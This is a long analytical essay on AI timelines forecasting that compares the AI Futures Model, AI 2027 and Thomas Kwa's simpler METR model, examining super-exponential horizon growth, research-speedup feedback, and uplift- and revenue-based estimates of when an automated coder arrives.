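The illustration assumes that the pace keeps rising, but that depends on how much more research gets done as software improves and how much harder the remaining improvements are to find. In the AI Futures Model, software efficiency S grows at the proportional rate S′/S = R × S^(−β), where R is research effort and β is the difficulty exponent. If compute and staff stay constant, research effort rises only because AI gets better. If R is then proportional to S^φ, doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^φ, and the growth rate S′/S is proportional to S^(φ−β).

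Growth therefore accelerates by itself only when φ exceeds β. If the two are equal, software efficiency grows exponentially. If φ is smaller, growth continues but keeps slowing.

For example, if β is 0.5, doubling software efficiency makes further improvement 1.41 times as hard. If the doubling also raises research effort by 60%, the next doubling takes 12% less time. If it raises research effort by only 25%, the next doubling takes 13% longer. In general, each doubling of S takes 2^(β−φ) times as long as the last. When φ exceeds β by 0.15, that ratio is about 0.9, which gives the same geometric series as before and the same kind of singularity, but in software efficiency.

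Feedback still matters when the condition fails, because compute and staff also grow in practice. If their growth alone would increase research effort at a steady rate a, software efficiency eventually grows at the rate a/β without AI help, and at a/(β − φ) with AI help that is too weak to sustain itself. For example, if the rate a doubles research effort every year and β is 0.5, software efficiency doubles every six months without AI help and every three months with AI help if φ is 0.25. Progress speeds up during the transition from the first rate to the second, then settles into ordinary exponential growth.

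A constant φ is also a simplification. Faster coding raises research effort only until something else limits research. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that AI agents that made many researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because experiments would still need compute. With software supplying half of progress, that would make overall progress 7.5% faster. In the AI Futures Model, even unlimited coding labour has a finite effect when compute is fixed, so coding's contribution to φ eventually falls towards zero. Improvements in research taste would then have to sustain the feedback, and whether they could do so alone matters mainly for takeoff.

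The condition does not involve d, the growth factor for time-horizon doublings. If d is 0.9 and φ is below β, effective compute never becomes infinite, but the horizon does once effective compute has grown enough. If d is 1 and φ stays above β, every doubling of the horizon needs the same progress, but the formula still gives an infinite horizon at a finite date because effective compute becomes infinite. Someone can consistently accept one singularity and reject the other, or reject both and still expect several years of acceleration.

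### How much of the AI 2027 date came from the speedup?

The original AI 2027 model had no counterpart to β. If AI made software research permanently twice as fast, software efficiency grew twice as fast forever, so its lead over a world without the speedup grew without limit. With β at 0.5 and steadily growing inputs, the same speedup would eventually leave software efficiency four times as high as it would otherwise have been, but growth would return to its old rate. If inputs double every year, a factor of four is a lead of one year.

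Lifland's May 2025 revision made each doubling of total research effort, counted from the beginning of the field, yield the same amount of progress. This is the same law as the equation above. Integrating that equation shows that S^β is proportional to the total research effort so far, so each doubling of the total multiplies software efficiency by 2^(1/β). Lifland and Jurkovic report that this change also delayed the benchmarks-and-gaps median by 8 months.

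Before the revision, critics disagreed about how much the speedup had mattered. Peter Johnson thought that it and the super-exponential term together determined the headline date. A commenter in the same discussion expected a more modest effect, with speedups making the superhuman coder arrive about 1.5 times as fast, and so predicted that removing them from the benchmarks-and-gaps model would move Lifland's median from about the start of 2029 to the start of 2031. The commenter then ran the code and got March 2031. titotal's four-year delay was for the same model and forecaster.

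The two runs may have switched off different parts of the speedup, which could explain why one delay was nearly twice as long as the other. Both delays are large for a forecast whose median was less than four years away.

Removing one source of acceleration at a time also understates their combined effect. In the illustration with a pace rising towards 2×, the two together save 37.7 months. Removing only the speedup adds back 6.3 months, and removing only the super-exponential term adds back 20.9. The remaining 10.5 months are added back only when both are removed, because either effect alone is enough to save them. The AI 2027 model with median inputs shows the same pattern. Johnson noticed this in the simpler model, where he thought the singularity obscured the importance of the research speedup.

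Johnson also objected that the AI labour in the model did not compete for chips with the experiments it was supposed to run. The original code did slow the growth of compute and staff late in the decade, so it had to combine a smaller human contribution with AI help. If AI multiplies whatever people do, a research speedup of 4 falls to 2 when the human contribution halves. If AI's work adds to theirs, the speedup falls only to 3.5. Lifland and Jurkovic took the geometric mean of the two results, about 2.6 in this case. This allowed for fewer new researchers but not for AI systems that lack the compute to test their ideas, so his objection about experiments still held.

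### Where the five years went

The AI Futures Model does include experiment compute. With Lifland's median inputs, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the time-horizon-extension model. Both dates assume super-exponential growth. The forecasters broke down the roughly five-year difference as follows.

| Change from the old model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
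| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counts as an input to software research | 1 year |

The two years in the first row come from adding diminishing returns, which the original model left out, and from reducing the help that AIs provide on the way to a superhuman coder. In the original model, an AI halfway to that milestone in orders of magnitude of effective compute was also halfway there in the logarithm of its research speedup. About half of the reduction in this intermediate help came from fixing the bug that had inflated it, and the rest from replacing that optimistic assumption.

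Earlier corrections to the time-horizon-extension model added a similar total of 22 months, 13 from the treatment of diminishing returns and 9 from the bug fix. The comparison is rough because those figures are changes in the median of many simulations, while the five-year breakdown compares single runs that use median inputs. The year for experiment compute arguably belongs with the two years for weaker speedups, since scarce compute is one of the main reasons that faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount.

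Most of the five-year shift came from changes to the model and its projected inputs. About 0.6 years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly since April 2025 than the old median inputs had implied. The forecasters noted that this left out the strong 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in late 2025.

Lifland kept the super-exponential term with only a slightly weaker median (d of 0.92 instead of 0.9), so none of the delay came from abandoning it. The delay made the term more important. In the illustration, the term shortens the timeline by 10 months when AI raises the pace of progress towards 8×, but by 31 months when AI doesn't help. The forecasts follow the same pattern. Using an exponential curve instead delays the AI 2027 model's superhuman coder by 20 months and the new model's automated coder by at least five years.

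### Counting the speedup twice

A forecaster who includes both effects has to estimate them separately, which is difficult because they look alike on a chart of time horizon against release date. In the illustration, a pace that rises towards 2× makes each doubling 4.2% shorter than the last even when d is 1, and 13.8% shorter when d is 0.9. Someone who measured 13.8% from the dates, attributed all of it to the inherent term and then added the research speedup would count the speedup twice and predict the milestone after 21.8 months instead of 26.3.

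The published AI 2027 chart shows how easy it is to conflate super-exponential growth with the speedup from automated research. In the chart, each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, compared with 10% in the model. AI Futures Project later said the larger cut could be viewed as a rough allowance for automated research. That shortcut is reasonable for a chart with no other speedup, but the full model already includes automation, so using 15% there would have counted it twice.

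A similar error affected the AI Futures Model until the summer of 2026. The forecasters converted the horizon trend into effective compute using their simulated history in which humans did all the research. This history was easier to calculate and had once been nearly the same as the real one. In August, AI Futures Project explained that the two were increasingly diverging and that using the simulated history had made the model's predictions too early.

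Suppose, with invented figures, that the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, 0.2 of which come from AI help. Each doubling then takes 0.4 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who leaves out AI help would divide 1.0 by three doublings a year and get 0.33. When the simulation then adds AI help back, growth returns to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the horizon doubles every 3.3 months instead of the measured four. Every later doubling also needs a sixth less progress than it should. A forecaster can easily catch this mistake by comparing the model's first simulated doubling time with the measured one.

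AI Futures Project listed the correction among its minor code changes, and its forecasts still moved slightly earlier in that update because of other changes. Without the correction, the error would have grown, because the gap between actual and human-only progress widens as AI does more of the research.

The super-exponential assumption can also affect runs that are supposed to exclude it. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts extending the horizon later, and doublings would already have shortened by then if growth was super-exponential. Partly for this reason, Lifland and Jurkovic lowered their median for the first doubling from 4.5 months to about 3. titotal pointed out that they used the shorter doubling in every run, including the exponential ones, in which doublings should not have shortened. Setting the probability of super-exponential growth to zero in that model would therefore not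 remove all of the assumption's effect.

Johnson accused Lifland and Jurkovic of double counting evidence. They had cited the fall in METR's doubling time as a reason to expect super-exponential growth. Johnson replied that their model also assumed AI was already accelerating research, which could explain the fall even if growth wasn't inherently super-exponential. Lifland answered that the two mechanisms were distinct. That is true, and a model can include both, but a forecaster can't count the same speed-up in full as evidence for each.

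By the model's figures, the overlap was small in 2025. The doubling time had halved, which would require software research to go three times as fast, but Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a speedup of only 1.1 times. Reinforcement learning or some other cause therefore had to explain nearly all of the halving. The overlap is probably much larger for the newer acceleration inside Anthropic, about 80% of which METR tentatively attributes to the use of AI in research. Anyone who lowers d to match that acceleration and then adds a research speedup would count most of the acceleration twice.

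## What does Thomas Kwa's simpler model predict without it?

Thomas Kwa's model has no super-exponential term, yet its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032. METR (2026) published the model in February as a research note, which took Kwa about 15 hours. The median is "late 2032" in the note's summary and "mid-2032" further down. The model leaves out the time horizon and has 8 parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33.

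Unlike the automated coder, Kwa's milestone covers all AI research work, including planning experiments, but it leaves up to 1% of that work to people. He regards its date as a rough forecast for either the automated coder or the superhuman AI researcher.

### Two equations

The model tracks software efficiency, S, and the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f. Software efficiency grows according to

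dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

L is human labour and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and with compute, and β is the difficulty exponent, as in the AI Futures Model. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so the equation divides L by the share of tasks left to them, 1 − f.

The share f depends on effective compute, C × S:

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C × S))^v).

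E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further effective compute turns into automation. f follows a logistic curve, like the one for coding in the AI Futures Model. Progress along the curve is easiest to measure in logits, where the logit of f is ln(f/(1 − f)). Each one-logit increase, such as from 50% to 73%, requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v). Kwa gives his range for 1/v, so a higher number means slower automation.

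| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of that total, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold a year in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

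Kwa calls these values educated guesses, based on other timelines models and on asking around. David Rein, another METR researcher, would raise the bottom of the range for 1/v to 2.1. The simulation draws each uncertain input independently, favouring values near the peak of its range over those at the ends.

### Simplifications that move the date

Some of the simplifications are deliberately conservative. For example, AI never does all of the research in this model, because the logistic curve only approaches its ceiling of 100%. Kwa finds the AI Futures Model's ceiling of 105% somewhat arbitrary.

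Kwa also assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, so automating half the tasks only doubles effective labour. In the AI Futures Model, which allows a little substitution between tasks, effective labour rises 2.8-fold.

METR's first published version of the note listed the absence of super-exponential horizon growth as a third conservative assumption. Kwa removed it from the list the next day. The edit makes sense, since the model has no time horizon and so needs no assumption about how fast the horizon grows.

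The way the model combines labour and compute makes its forecast earlier. It multiplies a power of labour by a power of compute, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas, so doubling labour raises research output by the same percentage however scarce compute is. In the AI Futures Model, scarce compute limits what extra labour can achieve, although the forecasters' plausible range for that limit includes the Cobb-Douglas case.

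Kwa asked Lifland why he hadn't simply used Cobb-Douglas. As Kwa recalls, Lifland answered that unlimited labour or unlimited compute would then give infinite progress even if the other stayed fixed. Kwa finds this less absurd than it sounds, because literally unlimited workers could do a training run by hand calculation. He also argues, more practically, that the ratio of labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 over the period, so the behaviour at infinity hardly matters.

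Kwa describes Cobb-Douglas as the one difference from the AI Futures Model that shortens timelines, but another of his assumptions probably does too. His model assumes that once AI can do a task, it is so much faster than people that the task never holds up research. In the AI Futures Model, AIs are at first only somewhat faster than people at a newly automated task.

Finally, the model has no separate term for research taste. Kwa treats early research taste as part of the planning that coding already involves, and ignores the superhuman taste that might come later, so the model doesn't cover takeoff. He notes that takeoff could be faster than his curves imply if superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient.

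### The date by hand

The 2032 date can be roughly checked without a simulation. If AI does 37.5% of the work in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, then reaching 99% takes a rise of 5.1 logits, from −0.5 to 4.6. With 1/v at 2.85, also the middle of its range, effective compute has to grow by 5.1 × 2.85, or about 14.6 natural-log units, which is a factor of roughly two million.

If software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, effective compute grows thirteenfold, so its natural log rises by ln 13, or 2.56, a year. Dividing 14.6 by 2.56 gives 5.7 years, or September 2031. The table gives results of the same calculation for both ends of the range of 1/v, and for milestones that leave more or less of the work to people.

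| Share automated | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 years | 3.0 years | 4.4 years |
| 99% | 3.0 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 99.9% | 4.3 years | 8.2 years | 12.1 years |

The predicted dates for 99% automation range from the end of 2028 to May 2034. They depend heavily on the choice of 99%, because each tenfold cut in the share of work left to people takes another 2.3 logits. With the middle value of 1/v, moving the milestone from 99% to 99.9% adds over two and a half years.

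The hand calculation gives September 2031, about a year earlier than the published median, because it keeps growth at its 2026 pace. In the model, compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029, so software also improves more slowly. Working through the full equations in half-year steps, with every input at the middle of its range, gives a date between August 2032 and early 2033, depending on when in 2029 the slowdown starts. By then software efficiency is growing about threefold a year instead of fivefold. The slowdown delays the date even more at the slow end of the range, where the run lasts longer.

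The hand calculation with Kwa's range for 1/v implies that 99% automation needs 3.3 to 9.3 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with a midpoint of 6.3. In the earlier illustration of the AI Futures Model, plausible settings gave a range of about 3 to 7.5 for the automated coder. So Kwa's model leaves at least as much uncertainty about how much progress is needed, even though he built it partly to avoid the uncertainty about the growth factor d.

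Kwa's model also doesn't assume that the time horizon grows exponentially. It goes straight from effective compute to automation, so it is compatible with horizon growth that is faster or slower than exponential. If the automated coder needed the same 6.3 orders of magnitude, then under the assumptions of that illustration, Lifland's required horizon of 125 years would correspond to a d of about 0.98, which is slightly super-exponential. Kokotajlo's December requirement of three years would correspond to a d of about 1.03, which is slower than exponential.

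### Why software efficiency stays finite

Research feedback could in principle produce a singularity in Kwa's equations even without a time horizon, but only if φ, the exponent that links research effort to software efficiency, exceeds β.

The second equation implies that 1/(1 − f) equals 1 + (C × S/E)^v. When AI does nearly all the work, the 1 hardly matters, so doubling S multiplies effective labour by almost 2^v and research output by almost 2^(vα). The effect is weaker earlier in the run, so φ never exceeds v × α.

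The largest v in Kwa's ranges is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the largest α is 0.35, which gives a product of 0.23, below the lowest β of 0.3. With these values, doubling software efficiency would raise research output by 18% at most and make further improvement 23% harder, so feedback falls just short of sustaining itself. At the middle of the ranges, it falls far short, because each doubling raises output by about 5% and makes improvement 57% harder.

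The model rules out a singularity only because of its parameter ranges. With v and α at their highest values and a β of 0.2, the same equations would produce one. Kwa's first version said that the model's structure made super-exponential growth "impossible" unless inputs grew super-exponentially. His revised version says, more accurately, that growth "happens to be subexponential" given certain parameter choices.

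Even the revised wording doesn't hold for every combination in the ranges. If β is 0.3 and the other inputs are at their middle values, growth in software efficiency speeds up from fivefold a year in January 2026 to more than twentyfold a year by the start of 2029. Compute and staff grow fast enough in those years to outpace the rising difficulty, and automation adds to the effect. Each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before until slower growth in inputs ends the acceleration. This would look like super-exponential growth for a few years, but the formula doesn't reach infinity at any date.

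### What the date depends on

Kwa tested the model by varying one parameter at a time and drawing the rest from their ranges. Higher values of β and 1/v delayed 99% automation the most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, still gave a median of 2034. The median reached 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6, which means AI would need a 37-fold gain in efficiency to go from automating half of the research to automating 73%.

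Labour's share of research output had little effect on the results. Kwa's explanation is that labour and compute both grow quickly, so it matters little which gets more weight. Compute per human or AI coder stays roughly constant in the runs that reach 99% automation around 2034, but falls well below today's level in faster runs.

The model's treatment of labour also makes research feedback weak. With α at 0.21, the middle of its implied range, going from 37.5% to 99% automation multiplies effective labour by about 60 but research output by only 2.4. Kwa reports that research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. At middle values, compute contributes a factor of roughly 140, automation 3 and additional staff 2, which multiplied together give a rise of about 900-fold.

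If AI's help with research stayed at its January 2026 level while everything else in the middle run continued as before, effective compute would reach the level that permits 99% automation less than a year later than in that run. So the 2032 date relies mainly on compute and software efficiency continuing to grow quickly, and on the curve that converts them into automation. It doesn't rely on the inherent super-exponential term or on AI speeding up AI research.

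A commenter, basil.halperin, reached a similar view by changing the equations. He first replaced Cobb-Douglas with a more general formula in which a shortage of labour or compute can hold back research. He had expected this to be crucial, as he thinks most economists would, but it delayed the date by perhaps two years. He then raised β so high that software efficiency stopped improving altogether. The model still reached 99% automation by 2045 through growth in compute alone. (The same calculation by hand, with middle values, gives a date in the late 2040s.)

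basil.halperin concluded that the assumed growth in compute and the shape of the automation curve drove much of the result, and said he didn't know how to judge whether that shape was plausible. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. He thought his main disagreement with economists' models was over whether AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

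Kwa argues that the logistic curve is the simplest choice, and that once AI does more than half of the research, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what is left. At the middle value of 1/v, each tenfold increase in effective compute would eventually automate a little more than half of the work people still do. One reader found this intuitive and noted that the share of tasks AI can't do then falls as a power of effective compute.

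But the tasks left until last may be unusually hard to automate. Research that depends on judgement is a likely example, since METR found that AIs do worse on tasks that require it. The share of tasks left to automate would then shrink more slowly than a logistic curve implies. Kwa's sensitivity analysis doesn't test for this, because it changes the curve's steepness but not its shape.

### How confident should the forecast be?

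Lifland welcomed a model based on uplift, but thought it "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa accepted that his view was more uncertain than the model's output. He had no well-considered probabilities, and suggested he might need other simple models for cases where progress takes longer.

Yet Kwa claims in the note that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means something like slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, no architectural breakthroughs, and no new way for companies to spend resources on better performance. His model supports the claim only indirectly. It doesn't represent the research taste that separates a superhuman researcher from an AI that can do 99% of today's research tasks, and a high enough value of 1/v pushes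 the median to 2036 without any wall.

Kwa told another reader that a forecaster shouldn't artificially widen a model's range to match a less certain overall view. A gap between the two more likely reflects factors the model leaves out, and the forecaster must then decide whether they are worth including. This is sensible, but it means that the spread of simulated dates doesn't capture the full uncertainty. One commenter was uncomfortable that this model, like many others, represents compute but not data. Researchers need realistic tasks to test whether an idea works, and more compute doesn't automatically supply them.

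Kwa and Lifland disagree about which guess is better informed, the one about uplift or the one about time horizons. Kwa made what he called an educated guess that AI gives companies like Anthropic an uplift equivalent to having 1.4 to 2.5 times as many staff. He thought the AI Futures Model's horizon inputs were also guesses, with no real empirical basis for requiring a horizon of 125 years or for making each doubling about 10% faster than the last. Lifland doubted that uplift would give much tighter ranges but allowed that it might give slightly better ones.

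Lifland's scepticism looks justified for v, which affects the date more than today's uplift does. One way to estimate v is to compare the share of research AI did at two dates. Suppose again that AI did 37.5% in January 2026 and that effective compute had grown thirteenfold over the previous year. If AI did 10% in January 2025, 1/v is 1.5. If it did 20%, 1/v is 2.9, close to the middle of Kwa's range, and if it did 25%, 1/v is 4.4, just above the top. If it did 30%, 1/v is 7.6, and 99% automation would take 15 years even with no slowdown in inputs. Nobody measured the January 2025 share, and values between 10% and 25% cover nearly the whole of Kwa's range.

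Kwa would have liked to test the model against past data, but AI did so little of the research before 2025 that there is almost no automation to compare with the model's curve.

Better data could narrow the range. Kwa suggests estimating today's share of automation with controlled trials, surveys of AI company staff, and records of coding agents at work. A week later, METR (2026) tried using such records, with an AI judge to estimate task length. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of people's estimates, though the comparison covered only 34 samples. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' effective output.

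One such measurement fixes the starting point of the curve but not its slope. To estimate v, researchers would have to repeat the same uplift study over several years, count the tasks that AI takes over each year, or give older models the jobs that people now give to newer ones. The last method could recover some of the missing data from past years, because researchers can still run many of the older models.

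## Do forecasts from uplift, revenue and compute agree?

In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating the time horizon, as before, and also by extrapolating coding uplift and AI company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called surprising and a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. The two new methods depend much less on super-exponential growth, but the agreement is only limited evidence that the forecast holds without that assumption, because the three estimates share authors, inputs and a model. By November, the group thought that all its August dates had been too late.

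### Four doublings instead of sixteen

Coding uplift is 1 when AI gives no help, so subtracting 1 leaves the extra speed that AI provides. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that this extra speed grows exponentially. It needs today's uplift (U₀), the uplift at the automated coder (U₁) and the time the extra speed takes to double (D). The wait is then

D × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they last about 21 months, from mid-August 2026 to May 2028. The table changes one of his values at a time and keeps the same start date.

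| Value changed | Doublings needed | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| extra speed doubles every 7 months | 4.2 | 30 | February 2029 |
| automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
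| automated coder needs an uplift of 100 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

Even a fivefold increase in the required uplift adds only a year to the forecast. Today's uplift matters a great deal if it is low. For example, an uplift of 1.2 gives five times as much extra speed as an uplift of 1.04 (20% rather than 4%), a difference of more than two doublings.

With so few doublings left, the forecast also depends less on the shape of the curve. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, as in the AI 2027 model, Kokotajlo's 21 months would fall to 18. In the earlier illustration with sixteen doublings, the same assumption halved the total time. The effect is this small only if AI is already useful. With an uplift of only 1.04 today, nearly nine doublings remain, and the assumption shortens the forecast by 14 months.

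The automation curve in Kwa's eight-parameter model, which has a ceiling of 100%, also makes the extra speed grow exponentially when effective compute grows at a steady rate. If AI does a share f of the coding in negligible time, uplift is 1/(1 − f).

The full AI Futures Model departs from this by letting the automation curve pass 100%. With the 105% ceiling that the forecasters used in December, the same reasoning gives

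uplift − 1 = 1.05y/(1 − 0.05y),

where y grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. The denominator stays near 1 at first but reaches zero when y is 20, which is when AI does all the coding. So the full model has a singularity of its own, though it matters only near the end. Both curves below start at an uplift of 2, with the extra speed doubling in five months at the initial rate.

| Months from now | Uplift with a 100% ceiling | Uplift with a 105% ceiling |
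|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 17.0 | 38.5 |

The higher ceiling brings an uplift of 20 forward by three and a half months. The growth factor for the time horizon, by comparison, moved the December model's date by five years or more. (In the full model, uplift stays finite because AI coders need compute to run.)

One reader asked how any amount of uplift could show that a company would be willing to fire its programmers. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly, the company would program 20 times as fast and still need people for the other 5%. AI takes over that last 5% within six months if the ceiling is 105%, but never does if the ceiling is 100%. The 20x requirement therefore depends on an assumption about the hardest tasks. Kokotajlo didn't measure the requirement. He started from the full model's uplift of 32 at the automated coder with median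 inputs, and reduced it because companies can use AIs even for coding tasks on which the AIs are less efficient than people.

### How much does AI help today?

Estimates of current uplift range from less than 1 to about 4, and the most rigorous ones are the lowest and the oldest.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which open-source developers could use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but as Kwa recounts, it had slowed them down by about 20%. Some of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools. METR's follow-up study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. By then, many developers disliked working without AI so much that METR couldn't run a proper trial. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated an average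 uplift of around 2, but the first trial had shown that developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

Anthropic's staff report the highest uplift. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that the true figure was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about what the question meant. Respondents were also estimating their output on whole projects, not their coding speed.

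Kokotajlo used Anthropic's surveys mainly to estimate the growth rate. In September 2025, the median answer for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.25, or 0.25 of extra speed. Over the next seven months, the extra speed rose twelvefold to 3, doubling about every two months. He lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview had arrived ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and then to five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

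If respondents exaggerated the extra speed by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would not change. But the September survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later one covered a much broader group. The September median is also so close to 1 that a small error in it changes the growth rate a lot. If it should have been 1.5, the corrected doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 3.5.

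Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt put the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6x when Anthropic's surveyed staff said 4x, and that the AI Futures team held a similar view. By August, Greenblatt's estimate had risen to 1.7x. It covers all the labour in AI research, so his figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. It allows for optimism in self-reports, but it is a private judgement that outsiders can't check.

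Kwa tried to avoid relying on opinions by using the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that research output depends equally on code and on everything else. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or 2.83, even if AI helps only with code.

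Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. His formula gives 2.75 if it is a poor replacement and 3.07 if it is a good one. In the first case, researchers would now spend little time coding, so AI must have made them at least 23 times as fast at it to produce so much code. In the second, they must be coding nearly all day, and each hour is only about four times as productive. Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up important code less than routine code, which lowered his range to between 2.3 and 2.7, and he settled on about 2.5.

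The weak point is the assumption that eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In METR's early trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Researchers also make things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks, and some write more code because they enjoy it. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and researcher uplift falls to 1.6, the same as Greenblatt's spring estimate.

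Kwa's 2.5 is also not directly comparable with Kokotajlo's 2. Kwa estimated the effect on a researcher's whole job, but the three-parameter model requires the effect on coding alone. In Kwa's simplest calculation, that effect is 8x. A forecaster who used 8x would expect the automated coder in March 2027.

The code figures also give some evidence about growth. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. The doubling time for output above the old level was therefore under two months at first, then five and a half months. The second figure is close to Kokotajlo's five months, but it comes from a single pair of quarters.

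### What revenue adds

The revenue method uses the relationship between the leading AI developer's annualised revenue and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Lifland and colleagues extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue the leading developer would have when it first gets an automated coder. The index gains about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, but they expected growth to slow soon and used medians of five- to sevenfold a year.

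thezvi's *AI #190* gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Suppose an automated coder corresponds to $1 trillion a year in revenue, a figure chosen only for illustration. Anthropic's revenue would reach that level in 18 months if it grew sixfold a year, or in 23 months if it grew fourfold. With sixfold growth, raising the requirement to $3 trillion would add seven months.

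Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, and it measures what customers actually pay for AI, whereas surveys can overstate how useful AI is. The formula also has no singularity, because revenue is proportional to a power of effective compute and so stays finite at any finite level of effective compute.

Revenue is only loosely connected to automated coding, though. A company can raise revenue without building a better AI, by using more of its compute to serve customers or by winning customers from a rival. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Anthropic cannot gain market share indefinitely, and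 nobody knows which growth rate will prevail after that.

### How independent are the three dates?

Kokotajlo wrote that the three methods gave him basically the same answer "independently", since he guessed the inputs before seeing the results. He took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. His overall median for the automated coder was November 2027. According to Lifland and colleagues, Lifland's was January 2030 and Halstead's January 2029. All three dates assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had moved only about half a year since April, when AI Futures Project relied on the time horizon, after the addition of two new methods and another quarter's evidence.

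Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians were 26 months apart, even though both used the same data and the same three methods. Each forecaster's three methods gave dates that were closer together than that. If uplift and revenue could determine the date without much judgement, the two medians should have moved closer together. Each forecaster's inputs seem to reflect a general view of how fast AI is moving, which makes the three methods agree. Someone who thinks progress is fast will tend to choose a short doubling time for uplift, a high growth rate for revenue and a modest requirement for the time horizon.

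The forecasters acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's predictions before setting his uplift values.

The three methods also feed into the same model. Its coding module has three unknowns: how much AI helps now, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The time-horizon and revenue methods set the compute requirement directly. The uplift method sets the current growth rate of uplift, and the model calculates the requirement from that. All three forecasts then use the same projections of compute and staff and the same equations for research feedback. An error in any of these would shift all three dates in the same direction, so the forecasts would still agree.

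The time-horizon method needs a growth factor, and the uplift and revenue methods don't. If Kokotajlo's and Lifland's super-exponential settings had made their dates far too early, the other two methods would probably have given later ones, unless the forecasters had also chosen overly fast inputs for those. The agreement is therefore modest evidence that the required effective compute in their time-horizon runs was not unreasonably low. It provides little evidence about whether the horizon itself grows super-exponentially.

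Halstead still thought the model was too confident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070.

### Setting the requirement by compute

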